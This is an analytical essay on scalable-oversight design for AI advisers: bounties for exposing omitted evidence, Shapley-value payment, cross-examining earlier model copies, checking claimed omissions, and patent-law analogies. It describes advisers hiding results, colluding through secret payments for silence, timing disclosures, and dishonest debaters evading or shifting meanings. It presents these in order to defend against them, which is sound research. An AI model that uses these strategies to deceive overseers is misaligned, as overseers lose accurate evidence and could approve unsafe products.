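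### Paying by the effect on the decision

The test for a changed decision also suggests how large the reward should be. The value of a disclosure is the value of the decision the overseer makes with it, minus the value of the decision the overseer would have made without it. Both values use the overseer's final probability of safety.

Without the stress test, the overseer would have approved the product. At the final probability of 0.6, approval is worth −6 and rejection 0, so the disclosure is worth 6.

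Suppose A also left out a customer complaint that is only 1.1 times as likely if the product is unsafe as if it is safe. On its own, the complaint lowers the odds of safety from 9 to about 8.2, a probability of 0.89. Approval is still worth about 5.6, so the overseer approves with or without the complaint, and disclosing it is worth 0.

A flat bounty gives the same reward for both. It also rewards B for splitting one omission into many. The failed stress test might have produced a summary, a data file, a set of photographs and an email from an engineer, and B could file a claim for each. Basing the reward on value removes the gain from splitting, because once the overseer has seen one full account of the failure, the others no longer affect the decision.

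| What B exposes | Probability of safety afterwards | Flat bounty of 6 per document | Payment by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed stress test | 0.60 | 6 | 6 |
| Minor complaint | 0.89 | 6 | 0 |
| Failed stress test, filed as four documents | 0.60 | 24 | 6 |

Paying a flat bounty only for omissions that change the decision would be simple, but the reward would jump at the decision threshold. The threshold in the product example is a factor of three, so a result 2.9 times as likely with an unsafe product as with a safe one would earn nothing. A result 3.1 times as likely would earn 6, even though the two options were almost equally good and the overseer gained only about 0.25 from the changed decision. B would therefore have a strong reason to argue for 3.1. Under payment by value, winning that argument would earn B only about 0.25.

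Payment by value also avoids paying for searches that aren't worth making. The previous section considered a search that costs B 1 and has a 5% chance of finding something decisive, which B would make only for a bounty above 10. If what B might find is worth 6 to the overseer, the search is worth 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 on average, and the designer should be content for B not to make it. (This assumes that the overseer's gains and B's costs are in the same units, which in training they often won't be.)

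The main difficulty is that the reward depends on numbers nobody knows exactly. If the failed stress test were four times as likely with an unsafe product as with a safe one, rather than six times, exposing it would earn 2.3, and if it were eight times as likely, 8.8. An adviser should never supply its own figure, and even a neutral estimate will often be so rough that a few reward bands make more sense than an exact amount.

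B can also inflate its reward after the decision has changed. Suppose that after the stress test, B presents another bad result that is twice as likely if the product is unsafe. The probability of safety falls to 0.43, at which approval would have been worth −12.9. The overseer was already going to reject the product, but the value the formula assigns to B's evidence rises from 6 to 12.9. A cap on the total reward for each decision limits this. Charging the reward to A also helps, because A then has a reason to produce any favourable evidence that would reduce it.

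### Evidence that matters only in combination

Suppose A withheld the results of a vibration test and a heat test. The tests measure different things, and each result is twice as likely if the product is unsafe as if it is safe. If B reveals the vibration result first, the probability of safety falls from 0.9 to 0.82, and the overseer would still approve. When B then reveals the heat result, the probability falls to 0.69. Approval is now worth −2.3, so the overseer rejects the product.

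If the designer rewards each disclosure as it arrives, the vibration test earns nothing and the heat test earns 2.3. If B had revealed them in the opposite order, the heat test would have earned nothing. The two tests contributed equally, so their rewards differ only because of the order in which B revealed them.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, stops an item's reward from depending on the order in which the evidence happened to arrive. It calculates how much each item adds in every possible order and sets the item's reward to the average.

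| Order of disclosure | Added by the vibration test | Added by the heat test |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration test first | 0 | 2.3 |
| Heat test first | 2.3 | 0 |
| Average | 1.15 | 1.15 |

The total is still 2.3, so the split doesn't affect an adviser that reveals both tests and is rewarded only on its total. The split matters when different advisers found the tests, or when training rewards each disclosure separately and would otherwise teach the model that revealing the vibration test was pointless.

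A simpler rule would reward each item for what it adds to all the others. Here each test would earn 2.3, for a total of 4.6, though the gain is only 2.3. The same rule gives too little when two advisers both find the stress test. Neither copy adds anything to the other, so both advisers get nothing, whereas the Shapley value would give them 3 each. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (2020) describes a related effect in a model of a market that pays people for information. When information was quick to obtain and most of the value lay in the first report, people sometimes put in less effort, because a second report reduced what the first was worth.

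It has two practical drawbacks. With ten omissions, the overseer has to work out what it would have decided with each of 1,024 possible combinations. Also, a human overseer can't forget a document after reading it, although a designer can run copies of an AI overseer on different combinations, or a sample of them.

The other drawback is that advisers can again increase their reward by splitting evidence. Suppose B found the vibration test and another adviser, C, found the heat test, so that each earns 1.15. If B submits the vibration test as two halves that are useless apart, the overseer now needs three items. Each item earns a third of 2.3, so B gets 1.54 and C gets 0.77. Dividing the gain between advisers instead of documents prevents this.

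The Shapley value also gives no reward to an adviser that finds only one of the two tests, because there is then no gain to divide. If the designer wants B to report such evidence, it has to give some reward for changing belief. The logarithm of the odds measures this change better than the probability does. The vibration and heat tests lower the probability by 8 and 13 points when B reveals them in that order, but each halves the odds, so each changes the logarithm by the same amount in either order. The reward should be small, since it also goes to evidence that has no effect on the decision.

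### Withheld prior art in US patent law

For most of a century, US patent law has rewarded people for exposing withheld evidence, under both broad and strict tests of materiality. This is an analogy, with lawyers and companies in place of AI advisers.

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention. To get one, an applicant has to persuade a patent examiner that the invention is new and not obvious. Nobody argues the other side at this stage, so the rules require the applicant to disclose any material "prior art" it knows of, meaning earlier inventions and publications that bear on the application. An opponent usually appears later, when the owner sues another company for infringement. If that company proves that the applicant deliberately withheld material prior art, it wins the case. Lawyers call this defence inequitable conduct.

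The reward is very large and depends little on how much the omission mattered. Johnson (2017) explains in *The Case for Eliminating Patent Law's Inequitable Conduct Defense* that if a court finds inequitable conduct regarding any part of a patent, the whole patent becomes unenforceable against everyone. The finding can also make related patents unenforceable and expose the owner to antitrust claims.

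An accuser can gain even if it never proves its case. The accusation opens the owner's earlier conduct to investigation, which can mean several more witnesses and many thousands more documents. It also makes the owner look dishonest to a jury. A wealthy defendant may therefore make a weak accusation just to push the owner to settle for less. The equivalent in an AI scheme would be an overseer that trusts A less because B has made an unchecked claim.

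#### How often companies made the accusation

The usual figures for how often patent infringement cases include an accusation of inequitable conduct were wrong. In *Therasense v. Becton Dickinson* (2011), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears all US patent appeals, cited an estimate of 80%. Rantanen (2013), in *Recalibrating Our Empirical Understanding of Inequitable Conduct*, traced that estimate to a 1988 committee paper that contained no data. Another study had reported a rise from 4% of cases in 2000 to 40% in 2008, but much of that rise probably came from growth in the database the study searched. The study also compared the number of court filings with the number of cases, although one case can produce many filings.

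Rantanen instead counted the cases in which a defendant's formal answer contained the words "inequitable conduct". The share was 26% in 2000, 41% in 2008 and 21% in 2012. These shares are well below 80% but still amount to a lot of accusations, and courts upheld very few of them. The Federal Circuit made a final finding of inequitable conduct about 2.5 times a year between 1983 and 2010. According to figures Rantanen cites, there were accusations in 3,033 cases from January 2005 to May 2010, and trial courts ruled on them in only 200.

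The rest were not necessarily false. Rantanen points out that the worst cases may settle before the facts become public. Some of the accusations he counted were also a single line in a list of standard defences. But the figures show that accusers seldom had to prove their claims, and a designer who wants honest claims shouldn't copy that.

#### Applicants who disclose too much

The threat of losing the whole patent also led many applicants to send the examiner every reference they could think of. According to Johnson, they avoided explaining which references mattered, because an explanation could give a future accuser something to attack.

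The US patent office (USPTO) reported in 2024 that applicants listed more than 50 items in about 13% of applications and more than 200 in about 4%. A few listed thousands or even tens of thousands. The office gives examiners about 80,000 extra hours a year to deal with the large lists, at a cost of $10 million, and considers many of the items irrelevant or repetitive. A minority of applications cause the problem, since 77% list fewer than 25 items. Kuhn, Younge and Marco (2020) likewise found in *Patent citations reexamined* that a small minority of applications now produces a large majority of patent citations, and that patents have become much less similar to the ones they cite, as one would expect if applicants were padding their lists.

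Examiners may not use the extra material at all. Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat (2010), in *Do Applicant Patent Citations Matter?*, studied more than a thousand cases and found that examiners ignored almost everything applicants submitted and relied on prior art they had found themselves. Johnson suggests that examiners may have learned to do this in response to burying. If that is right, the penalty for omission left them worse informed than before. The 2010 study doesn't establish why examiners ignored the submissions, and they may trust their own searches more.

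The office has tried to discourage long lists. In 2006 it proposed requiring applicants who listed more than twenty references to explain their relevance, but it never adopted the rule. In 2024 it introduced a fee of $200 for more than 50 items, rising to $800 for more than 200. Borella and Rich (2024) explain that applicants still disclose everything because adding a reference costs far less than facing even an accusation of omitting one. For example, if a patent is worth $10 million and leaving out a marginal reference has a one in 10,000 chance of destroying it, the omission costs $1,000 on average, which is more than the highest fee for the entire list.

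An AI adviser would face the same calculation if it lost everything for one omission and nothing for showing too much. Limiting A's penalty to the omitted document's value to the overseer weakens the incentive to show too much, because A then loses nothing by leaving out a worthless document.

Researchers disagree about whether the threat made applicants more honest. EPFL's *New publication on Strategic Citation by Prof. Kenneth Younge* describes a 2012 estimate that applicants withhold 21% to 33% of relevant citations, and a newer paper that rejects the estimate because the method behind it doesn't match the legal standards or how applicants actually work.

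#### The stricter test and its effects

The definition of materiality has moved from something like the reasonable-overseer test to the changed-decision test.

| Standard | A withheld reference was material if |
|---|---|
| Patent office rule, 1977 | a reasonable examiner would probably have considered it important |
| Patent office rule, 1992 | it added something new and either made an initial case for refusing the patent or contradicted the applicant's position |
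| *Therasense*, 2011 | the office would have refused part of the patent if it had known of the reference |

Before *Therasense*, courts had also allowed strong proof of materiality to make up for weak proof of intent. The 2011 decision ended this, and the accuser now has to prove separately that the applicant knew of the reference, knew it was material and deliberately withheld it. Mondaq's *TheraSense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson & Co* explains that the court made an exception for "affirmative egregious misconduct", such as filing a plainly false sworn statement. In such cases the accuser needn't show that the misconduct changed the office's decision. According to Jones Day's *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson* (2011), the court also said that judges should generally strike down the whole patent only where the misconduct brought the owner an unfair benefit.

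Noonan (2011) notes that four of the court's judges dissented on materiality, preferring the patent office's own, broader definition to the stricter test.

Accusations became less common, but the decline began before the decision. In Rantanen's figures, the share of cases with an accusation fell from 41% in 2008 to 35% in 2010, then to 29% in 2011 and 21% in 2012. The earlier fall may have been caused by *Exergen v. Wal-Mart*, a 2009 ruling that required accusers to state exactly who had withheld what, when, where and how. Rantanen warned that the economy, a change in legal fashion or chance could also explain the trend. His update, *Trends in Inequitable Conduct* (2013), found a further decline that might have been levelling off.

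In *The Exergen and Therasense effects*, Swanson compared several periods and concluded that *Therasense* was probably not needed to discourage weak accusations, and that it had made genuine misconduct too hard to prove. He recommended returning to the patent office's lower standard of materiality while keeping the stricter rules on how to make an accusation. If he is right, a designer troubled by weak claims should first require B to name the document, and only then consider a stricter test of materiality.

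*Therasense* didn't end over-disclosure either. Thirteen years later, the patent office was still paying examiners to read long lists. The lists might have been even longer under the old test, but an applicant who can lose the whole patent has a reason to be cautious even when that is unlikely.

Intent is the patent law requirement that a bounty can most easily drop. Courts require it because they are deciding whether to take away someone's property. An overseer needs to know about the failed stress test whether A hid it deliberately or overlooked it, and trying to prove what a language model intended would make each claim much harder to settle.

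### Saving evidence for a better moment

A large bounty can give advisers a reason to save evidence for later, most easily when payment depends on the order of disclosure. If B has the vibration test and C has the heat test, the first to disclose earns nothing and the second earns 2.3, so both wait.

Economists have found the same behaviour in models of prediction markets, where traders take turns updating a shared forecast and each earns the amount by which their update improves its score. This payment rule is close to a bounty for moving the overseer's belief. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves that if each trader's information becomes more valuable once the others' is known, and some technical conditions hold, then in every equilibrium each trader reveals nothing until the trader before them has had a last chance to trade.

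*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) analyzes a version with two people, in which Alice can speak before and after Bob, who speaks once. If their information overlaps, so that each piece is worth less once the other is known, there is an equilibrium in which Alice reveals hers at once. If the pieces are worth more together, there is an equilibrium in which she waits until Bob has spoken. Paying by Shapley value removes the advantage of speaking second, but the designer then has to withhold payment until all the evidence is in.

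Evidence can also become more valuable because the stakes rise. Suppose the overseer first decides whether to approve a small trial of the product, with a tenth of the usual gains and losses, and later decides on a full launch. Exposing the stress test is worth 0.6 before the trial and 6 before the launch. B would do better to stay silent until the launch decision, even though people in the trial would then use a product that the overseer would have rejected.

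A better rule credits an early disclosure with every later decision that it changes. If B exposes the test before the trial, it earns 0.6 at once and another 6 when the overseer, who would otherwise have approved the launch, rejects it. By waiting, B would lose the 0.6 and gain nothing. This works better than refusing to reward evidence that B's access logs show it had at the time of the trial. Under that rule, B might delay its search or, once it had missed the deadline, never disclose what it had found.

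### Collusion over the bounty

Suppose winning the verdict earns 10, and the designer pays a bounty of 6 from its own funds. If A shows the failed stress test itself, the overseer rejects the product, so B earns 10 and A earns nothing. If A leaves the test out and B exposes it, the overseer still rejects the product, but B earns 16. A is no worse off, and the pair has gained 6. They can share the gain by swapping roles in the next case.

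This doesn't require an agreement. A loses nothing by leaving the test out and might win if B misses it, so training would tend to teach A to omit such evidence and B to collect the bounty for exposing it. A high number of upheld claims would then look like success, even though the bounty itself had encouraged many of the omissions.

Charging the bounty to A removes the joint gain only if A pays the same 6 that B receives. If A pays less, the pair still profits from planted omissions, and if A pays more, both can gain from A paying B to stay quiet. With a charge of 10 and a bounty of 6, B's silence gains A 20, because A wins the verdict reward and avoids the charge, while B gives up 16. Any secret payment between 16 and 20 leaves them both better off, and the overseer approves an unsafe product. When the charge and the bounty are both 6, A gains 16 from B's silence and B loses 16, so no secret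 payment can leave both better off.

That calculation includes only the rewards inside the scheme. Swanson recounts a 1940s patent case in which the rivals could also make a deal with each other. During a patent office dispute between two companies, Automotive and Precision, Automotive discovered that Larson, a Precision employee, had falsely claimed to be the inventor and sworn to false dates. Exposing him would have served the public, but Automotive settled and took over the tainted application, which later became a patent. The concealment failed only because Automotive later sued Precision for infringing that patent, and in 1945 the Supreme Court threw the case out.

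## Cross-examining the opposing adviser

A bounty rewards Adviser B for omissions it has found. B could find more by asking Adviser A what it left out, but A would give whatever answer suited its case. In the cross-examination Barnes and colleagues described in a 2020 post, B instead questions an earlier copy of A that doesn't yet know what answer will suit its case.

### Why ordinary questions failed

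In the team's debates about physics puzzles, two people exchanged short typed messages, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to identify the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. In the early debates, even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour didn't reach that accuracy.

Dishonest debaters often got away with not answering questions. In a debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Judges struggled to keep track of which questions were unanswered.

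Stricter rules made the debaters settle one narrow claim at a time, but ambiguity then became the problem. Each argument was limited to 250 characters, which is rarely enough to define an unfamiliar idea. A dishonest debater could wait to see which part of the argument the opponent attacked, then choose the meaning that made that part true.

### Questioning a copy from earlier in the debate

Cross-examination removes the advantage of waiting. It works as follows:

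1. B picks something that A wrote earlier, which can be a claim, an objection or an answer to a previous question.
2. B writes a question of at most 200 characters.
3. A copy of A, restored to the moment just after it wrote that text, answers in at most 200 characters. It has seen nothing that came later.
4. B can put the same question to about ten such copies, which can't communicate with each other.
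5. B chooses an answer to show the judge, and the question and answer take the place of an argument in the transcript.

The judge reads only what B chooses to show, so the questioning itself takes up none of the judge's time.

In one of the post's examples, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). To reach five, the debater counts three primes up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, there are two, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, there is only one. The debater wants to use the first meaning to defend the count and the second to defend the addition.

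The honest debater asks an earlier copy of its opponent to define the phrase using the symbols for "greater than", "less than" and "equals". The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and up to 10. The honest debater objects that this range contains one prime, and the judge need only check five numbers. If the copy had chosen the other meaning, the honest debater would have objected to the addition instead.

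The second example is an ice cube that contains an air bubble and floats in water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the ice sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. But a floating object displaces its own weight in water, so if the ice weighs 90 grams, it displaces 90 cm³ both before and after the air escapes. If the bubble is 20 cm³ and lies below the waterline, that volume is at first 70 cm³ of ice and 20 cm³ of air, and later all ice. More ice is under water, but the total volume displaced is the same, so nothing spills.

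The honest debater asks earlier copies of its opponent whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice alone or the ice and the air. If they usually say the ice alone, the honest debater accepts that the displacement increases and attacks the conclusion that water spills. If they usually say both, it attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If they refuse to choose, it can rephrase the question and eventually show the judge a refusal.

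Repeating the question makes it hard to change meanings undetected. If each copy has a 30% chance of giving the less common answer, ten copies will produce at least one contradiction about 97% of the time.

Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples, but they give no figures comparing judges' accuracy with and without it. The debaters were human, so the examples are only an analogy for AI advisers.

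### The theoretical gain

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues showed in their original paper that debate between perfect debaters can settle any problem in this class, even with a judge who could never solve it alone.

With cross-examination, debate can settle any problem in NEXP. In this class, a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer could check, but the proof's length may double each time the problem grows slightly. NEXP contains all of PSPACE, and most computer scientists believe it is larger, although nobody has proved this.

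To see why the copies help, suppose A claims that a calculation of about a million steps ends in a certain result. The working at each step fills a ledger too long for the judge to read, so A describes the start, the midpoint and the end in one sentence each. If the result is wrong, at least one half of the calculation contains an error. But A's sentence about the midpoint fits many possible ledgers. Some follow correctly from the start and others lead to the end, so A can defend whichever half B attacks by choosing a ledger that suits it.

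B therefore asks earlier copies of A for exact entries in the midpoint ledger. If the copies agree, they have committed A to one ledger, and B can tell which half contains the error. B then repeats the process on that half. After about twenty rounds, only one step is still in dispute, and the judge can check it. If the copies disagree about an entry, B shows the judge the two contradictory answers.

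The same gain appears in the older theory of interactive proofs. A checker can verify more by questioning several provers separately, much as police do with suspects, than by questioning only one.

The result requires debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that this leaves open whether real models could carry out the strategy and whether a dishonest debater would have the advantage when computing power is limited. The argument also assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows, which is a bad assumption about hidden evidence.

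### Asking about omitted evidence

Using cross-examination to look for omissions extends the original method, and there seems to be no published test of it.

In the product example, A withheld a failed stress test. B could question copies of A restored to the point just after its opening argument. It could ask them which results A considered before recommending approval, and also ask directly whether anyone ran a stress test. How useful the answers are depends on their pattern.

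| Answers from the copies | What B gains |
|---|---|
| All say that there was a stress test | An admission to quote, and grounds to demand the result |
| Some say yes and others no | A contradiction to show the overseer, and a reason to search for the report |
| All say no | Nothing, unless B can find the report and set it beside the denial |
| All avoid the question | An evasive answer to show the overseer, which proves little |

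Evasion hurts A less here than it hurts a debater in the physics debates. There, a debater who won't say whether a claim is true can't then use the claim, because the opponent can show the judge the refusal. But A can rely on its two good results without mentioning a third. The designer can make evasion more damaging by requiring A to state in its opening argument that it has disclosed every test result it knows of. If a copy then avoids the question about the stress test, it undermines a claim that A has made.

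B could also ask what result would make A withdraw its recommendation. Suppose most of A's copies say they would withdraw it if the product failed below its rated load. If B then shows that the product failed at 80% of that load, A can't easily dismiss the result as minor, because its own copies set the standard before they knew how B would use it. A can likewise ask B's copies what would count as a serious problem, and quote their answers if B later presents a trivial complaint as grounds for rejection.

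Questions about details can expose even a flat denial as false. Suppose the laboratory used four samples in each of three tests. B asks one copy of A how many tests there were, and another how many samples the laboratory used. If the first says two and the second says twelve, B has found a contradiction, because two tests would account for only eight of the samples. To avoid this, the copies would need to have settled on the same false details before B asked, and every further question makes that harder.

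B can also ask a copy that has seen nothing of the case what tests a manufacturer would normally run on a product like this. If the copy lists a stress test, the overseer learns that one probably exists and can become suspicious of A's silence about it. This partly makes up for an overseer's not knowing about stress tests, and it may help even if B has no access to A's records.

### What questioning cannot find

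If A has never heard of the stress test, every copy will truthfully say that it knows of none. Barnes and colleagues told judges to accept as true whatever both debaters agreed on, because at least one debater was honest. If neither adviser has found the stress test, both will agree that there isn't one, and an overseer who follows that instruction would become more confident that no test exists than if nobody had asked. When the advisers agree that there is no such evidence, the overseer should conclude only that neither knows of any.

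The method also fails if every copy conceals the evidence in the same way. Comparing copies shows whether A's answers depend on what happened later in the debate. If training has taught A to deny bad results whenever anyone asks, every copy will deny them, and B will have no contradiction to quote. The designer could instead restore a copy from after A had read the records but before it learned which side to argue, so it would have no side to protect. This would require assigning sides late and at random, and a model might still learn to hide anything that could hurt whichever side it gets.

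The theoretical strategy avoids these problems because B already knows how A's copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues justified this by saying that the debaters are copies of each other. A reader objected that two copies given different puzzles would each focus on its own and learn little about the other's. The reply was that the debaters could share the model's internal activity as well as its trained weights, although it was uncertain how to arrange this. B would then have direct access to what A had noticed in the records, and A would find it much harder to hide omissions from B.

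### Pointing to one entry in a full list

Researchers also use "cross-examination" in a narrower sense, in which one debater writes out every step of its reasoning and the other points to a single mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little the judge then has to read. They represent the reasoning as a network of simple logical operations, each with two inputs and one output. For a network of *m* operations, the judge needs to read at most

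log₂ *m* + 3

bits, where a bit is a single yes-or-no value. With about a million operations, log₂ *m* is 20. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which operation the second debater has challenged, one bit for its claimed output and two for its inputs, or 23 bits in total. The judge then checks whether that output follows from those inputs.

B can't point to an omission as a mistake in any step that A has written down. The designer could address this by making A list every record it could search and mark each one as shown or not shown. B would then point to one missing or wrongly marked record, and the overseer would check only that. This again extends the theorem, which concerns calculations. The judge in the theorem already knows which operations the network should contain, but the overseer would need an independent index, such as the laboratory's numbered log of tests, to tell that test 5B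 is missing from A's list.

### How a losing adviser can exploit the rules

Barnes and colleagues worried that their rules encouraged weak objections. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. If the debater challenges it, the debate can move to that objection, and whoever wins the narrower dispute wins the whole debate. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning the debate therefore gains by raising any objection it has more than a 10% chance of winning.

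In the product example, suppose B is losing, with a 10% chance of winning. It claims that A hid a corrosion test, which nobody ran, and expects a 25% chance of convincing the overseer. Raising the claim more than doubles B's chance of winning. A may not contest it. If A has a 75% chance of winning the dispute, but would still win the debate 80% of the time after conceding it, A does better to concede. Both advisers then appear to the overseer to accept an omission that never happened. With a penalty for failed claims, B would need a better chance of success to make one worthwhile.

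The researchers also suspected that the game had no equilibrium, so training might never settle. They compared it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of one another and teammates lose unless they make the same move. If a team always plays rock, the other team can predict this and play paper, but teammates who choose at random match only a third of the time. A debater's copies similarly have to agree with each other while staying unpredictable to an identical opponent.

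A dishonest debater might also use the questioning to cause confusion and force a draw. At the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* discussed a related problem, in which an argument is so long that neither debater can find its flaw.

### Challenges that a debater can win by guessing

Nobody can restore a human debater to an earlier point in a debate, so Barnes and colleagues designed two substitutes. In one, the debate goes back to an earlier round whenever a debater gives an unexpected answer. That debater commits to the answer, and both debaters continue from there. This depends on good faith, because a debater who is about to lose could keep sending the debate back.

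The other substitute uses teams of two. Partners A\* and B\* leave the room while A and B debate. If A suspects that B has adjusted an answer to suit the later argument, A can challenge it. B\* then reads the debate only up to the earlier point and answers the same question. A\* reads the whole debate and guesses which answer came from B\*. If A\* is right, A's team wins outright.

A reader of the post by Barnes and colleagues noticed that a blind guess is right half the time. A team with a 20% chance of winning could therefore raise it to 50% by issuing a challenge, even if a wrong guess meant immediate defeat. The challenge also lets A\* read everything that has happened, so a team might use one just to bring its absent partner up to date. If the rules allow only one challenge per debate, a dishonest team could use it early so that the honest team can't.

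The reader argued that a baseless challenge should almost never win. Another suggestion came closer to achieving this. A asks a yes-or-no question about an earlier round, and both B and B\* answer it, with B\* working from B's notes up to that round. A wins if their answers differ, so a baseless challenge gains nothing when B and B\* agree.

However, A can make honest partners disagree by asking an abstruse question, such as whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. If each partner is equally likely to answer yes or no, they will differ half the time, and A is back to even odds. The partners can also defeat the method by agreeing to always say yes. One proposed fix was to reverse the question at random, so that one partner hears "Is the animal a dog?" and the other "Is the animal not a dog?" Another was for A to phrase the question so that "yes" helps A's case.

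Free-form answers avoid the always-yes trick, but someone has to decide whether two answers really differ. "Dog" and "canine" mean the same thing in most debates, but might not in a debate about wolves. The original team game left this judgment to A\*, who could tell whether the difference mattered to the argument.

Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested the team version, and the readers offered no tests of their repairs. A simpler repair for AI advisers is to stop a mismatch between answers from deciding the whole debate. B would show the overseer the conflicting answers, and the overseer would decide what they prove. The overseer could also reject unclear or irrelevant questions before any copy answers them.

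Punishing contradictions has some merit, though. Barnes and colleagues worried that a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives a model no reason to become slightly less dishonest. The reader who had criticised the challenge rule replied that if both debaters lie, the one who lies more will usually be caught first, so each has a reason to lie less. The reader added that this depends on how much judges reward accuracy about irrelevant points.

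### Trying it with language models

Language models are much easier to copy than people, because a program can cut the transcript at the chosen point, add B's question, and run the model on it ten times. Yet no published experiment seems to have had one model question earlier copies of its rival and quote the answers to a judge.

Later debate experiments use other formats. In the interactive version of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the judge asks the questions. Each debater is told to answer "in a way that most supports your argument", and it has read the whole exchange, so it can adjust its answers to fit what came before. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives debaters three rounds of argument and forbids them to abandon their side. It instructs them to point out flaws in each other's reasoning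 but gives them no way to question an earlier copy. A designer who adds cross-examination to such a debate should state that admitting a fact doesn't count as abandoning a side.

The best evidence so far comes from tests of single models. These are only analogous to cross-examination, because no opponent asks the questions and the model has no evidence to conceal. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) compares a model's answers to a question before and after a change in the surrounding context. Across six benchmarks and 16 main models, stable answers were more likely to be correct. That supports using consistency as a clue, but a model that has learned to conceal a test result could also give perfectly stable answers.

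Honest models contradict themselves too. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) tests this with a guessing game in which one model secretly picks one of ten numbers and another asks yes-or-no questions to identify it. If the first model never writes its number down, it may not keep to one choice, and may instead work out a new one that fits its earlier answers each time. A reader of the 2020 post had described a player doing this deliberately, changing the secret word whenever the guesser gets close. An honest adviser could do it by accident if it had a meaning in mind but hadn't recorded it. Giving each adviser private notes that its copies can also read would help the copies answer consistently.

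The rule that lets B choose which answer to show makes honest mistakes more dangerous. If an honest adviser gives a wrong answer 5% of the time, at least one of ten copies will give a wrong answer about 40% of the time, and B can show the overseer only that one. Showing all ten answers would let the overseer see that nine agree.

An AI overseer also has to notice a contradiction once B presents it. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models contradictory statements about the locations of fictional places, and asked them either to work out where one place lay relative to another or to report that the statements conflicted. Across 380 cases, GPT-4o reported the conflict 15% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 58% and o4-mini 99%. These models are old, so a current overseer would probably do well on this task, but two conflicting accounts of a test programme may be harder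 to compare than statements about location.

The overseer shouldn't uphold a claim of omission because of a contradiction alone, since honest copies sometimes make mistakes. Dishonest copies can also agree, so consistent answers don't prove that nothing was left out. If nine copies of A deny that there was a stress test and one mentions a failure at 80% of the rated load, that copy may have invented the failure or accidentally admitted it. Either way, the overseer can ask the laboratory about that result.

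## Checking whether a claimed omission is real

Contradictory answers from an adviser's copies suggest that something may be missing, but the overseer still has to check Adviser B's claim before rewarding it. The overseer has four questions to answer, and starting with the quickest ones rules out many bad claims before anyone has spent much time on them.

| Question | What software can do | What needs judgment |
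|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence exist? | Look up the document and match B's quotation against it | Whether a document from outside the shared records is genuine |
| Was it absent from what A showed? | Search A's submission | Whether a passage in different words discloses the same thing |
| Did A have it? | Read the access permissions and dates | Very little, once the designer has defined possession |
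| Does it matter? | Compare the decisions of overseer copies that have and haven't seen it | How much weight the evidence deserves |

### Matching a quotation to its source

B's claim should give the document's number, a page and an exact quotation. A program can then open the document and look for those words. If B claims that A hid a corrosion test that nobody ran, there is no document to open, and the program can reject the claim with almost no computation.

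This works only if neither adviser can add to or change the records. Otherwise B could create a report and then claim to have found it. If B's evidence comes from outside these records, the overseer has to ask the source whether it is genuine, which in the cladding case would have meant writing to the French laboratory.

Debate researchers have relied on this kind of check for several years. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used software that highlighted verified quotations, and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* used a similar check. Both checks stopped debaters from passing off invented lines as quotations from the source text, but debaters could still misdescribe the text in their own words.

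The software checks only that the quoted words appear in the source. Suppose the laboratory wrote, "The sample showed no cracking at 60% of the rated load and failed at 80%." If A quotes the sentence only as far as "rated load", the quotation will match even though it omits the failure. If the source is a story, a debater can also accurately quote a character who is lying.

Showing the overseer the whole paragraph around each quotation would reveal that the sentence about cracking was shortened. It wouldn't reveal a correction thirty pages later, so B should be free to quote that correction without it counting toward B's word limit. Scanning errors can make an accurate quotation fail to match, so a failed match doesn't prove dishonesty, and the program should give B a chance to correct the wording.

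### Searching what the other adviser showed

The next check is harder, because the overseer has to establish that something isn't there. Scientific peer review offers a useful analogy, since reviewers often complain that a paper leaves something out. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, had a language model check such complaints against 101 papers from a 2021 machine-learning conference. The procedure was as follows:

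1. The model received the reviewer's sentence, a version of it rewritten as a statement about the paper, and the full paper. For example, "you never explain how T is chosen" became "The paper explains how T is chosen".
2. To refute the criticism, the model had to quote at least eight consecutive words from the paper. A program confirmed that the words were there and downgraded the verdict if they weren't.
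3. To uphold a claim that something was missing, the model had to list at least three terms that it had searched for without success.
4. If the paper contained something related but incomplete, the model called the criticism partly right. If it couldn't tell, it had to say so.

The model judged 7,747 criticisms and refuted 1,164 (15%). In 89.1% of those, or about 1,037, the reviewer had assumed that the paper lacked something. For example, one reviewer was surprised to see no mention of a particular article on imitation learning, but the paper had a sentence describing it.

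Some of those reviewers may have been right about the version they read. The checker used the final published papers because the earlier versions weren't available, and authors may have added the missing material in response to the criticism. Liu and colleagues can't tell how often this happened. An overseer can avoid the problem by saving a copy of A's submission before B files any claims.

The human decision makers in the study did little to filter out false criticisms. For each paper, a senior reviewer read the reviews and wrote a note explaining the decision. An issue raised by one reviewer reached the note 5.7% of the time, and an issue raised by three or more reached it 56.5% of the time. Among issues that only one reviewer had raised, about 5% reached the note whether the checker had upheld or refuted them. Criticisms that a separate committee also made were no more likely to survive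 the check, so an overseer shouldn't uphold B's claim just because another adviser makes the same one.

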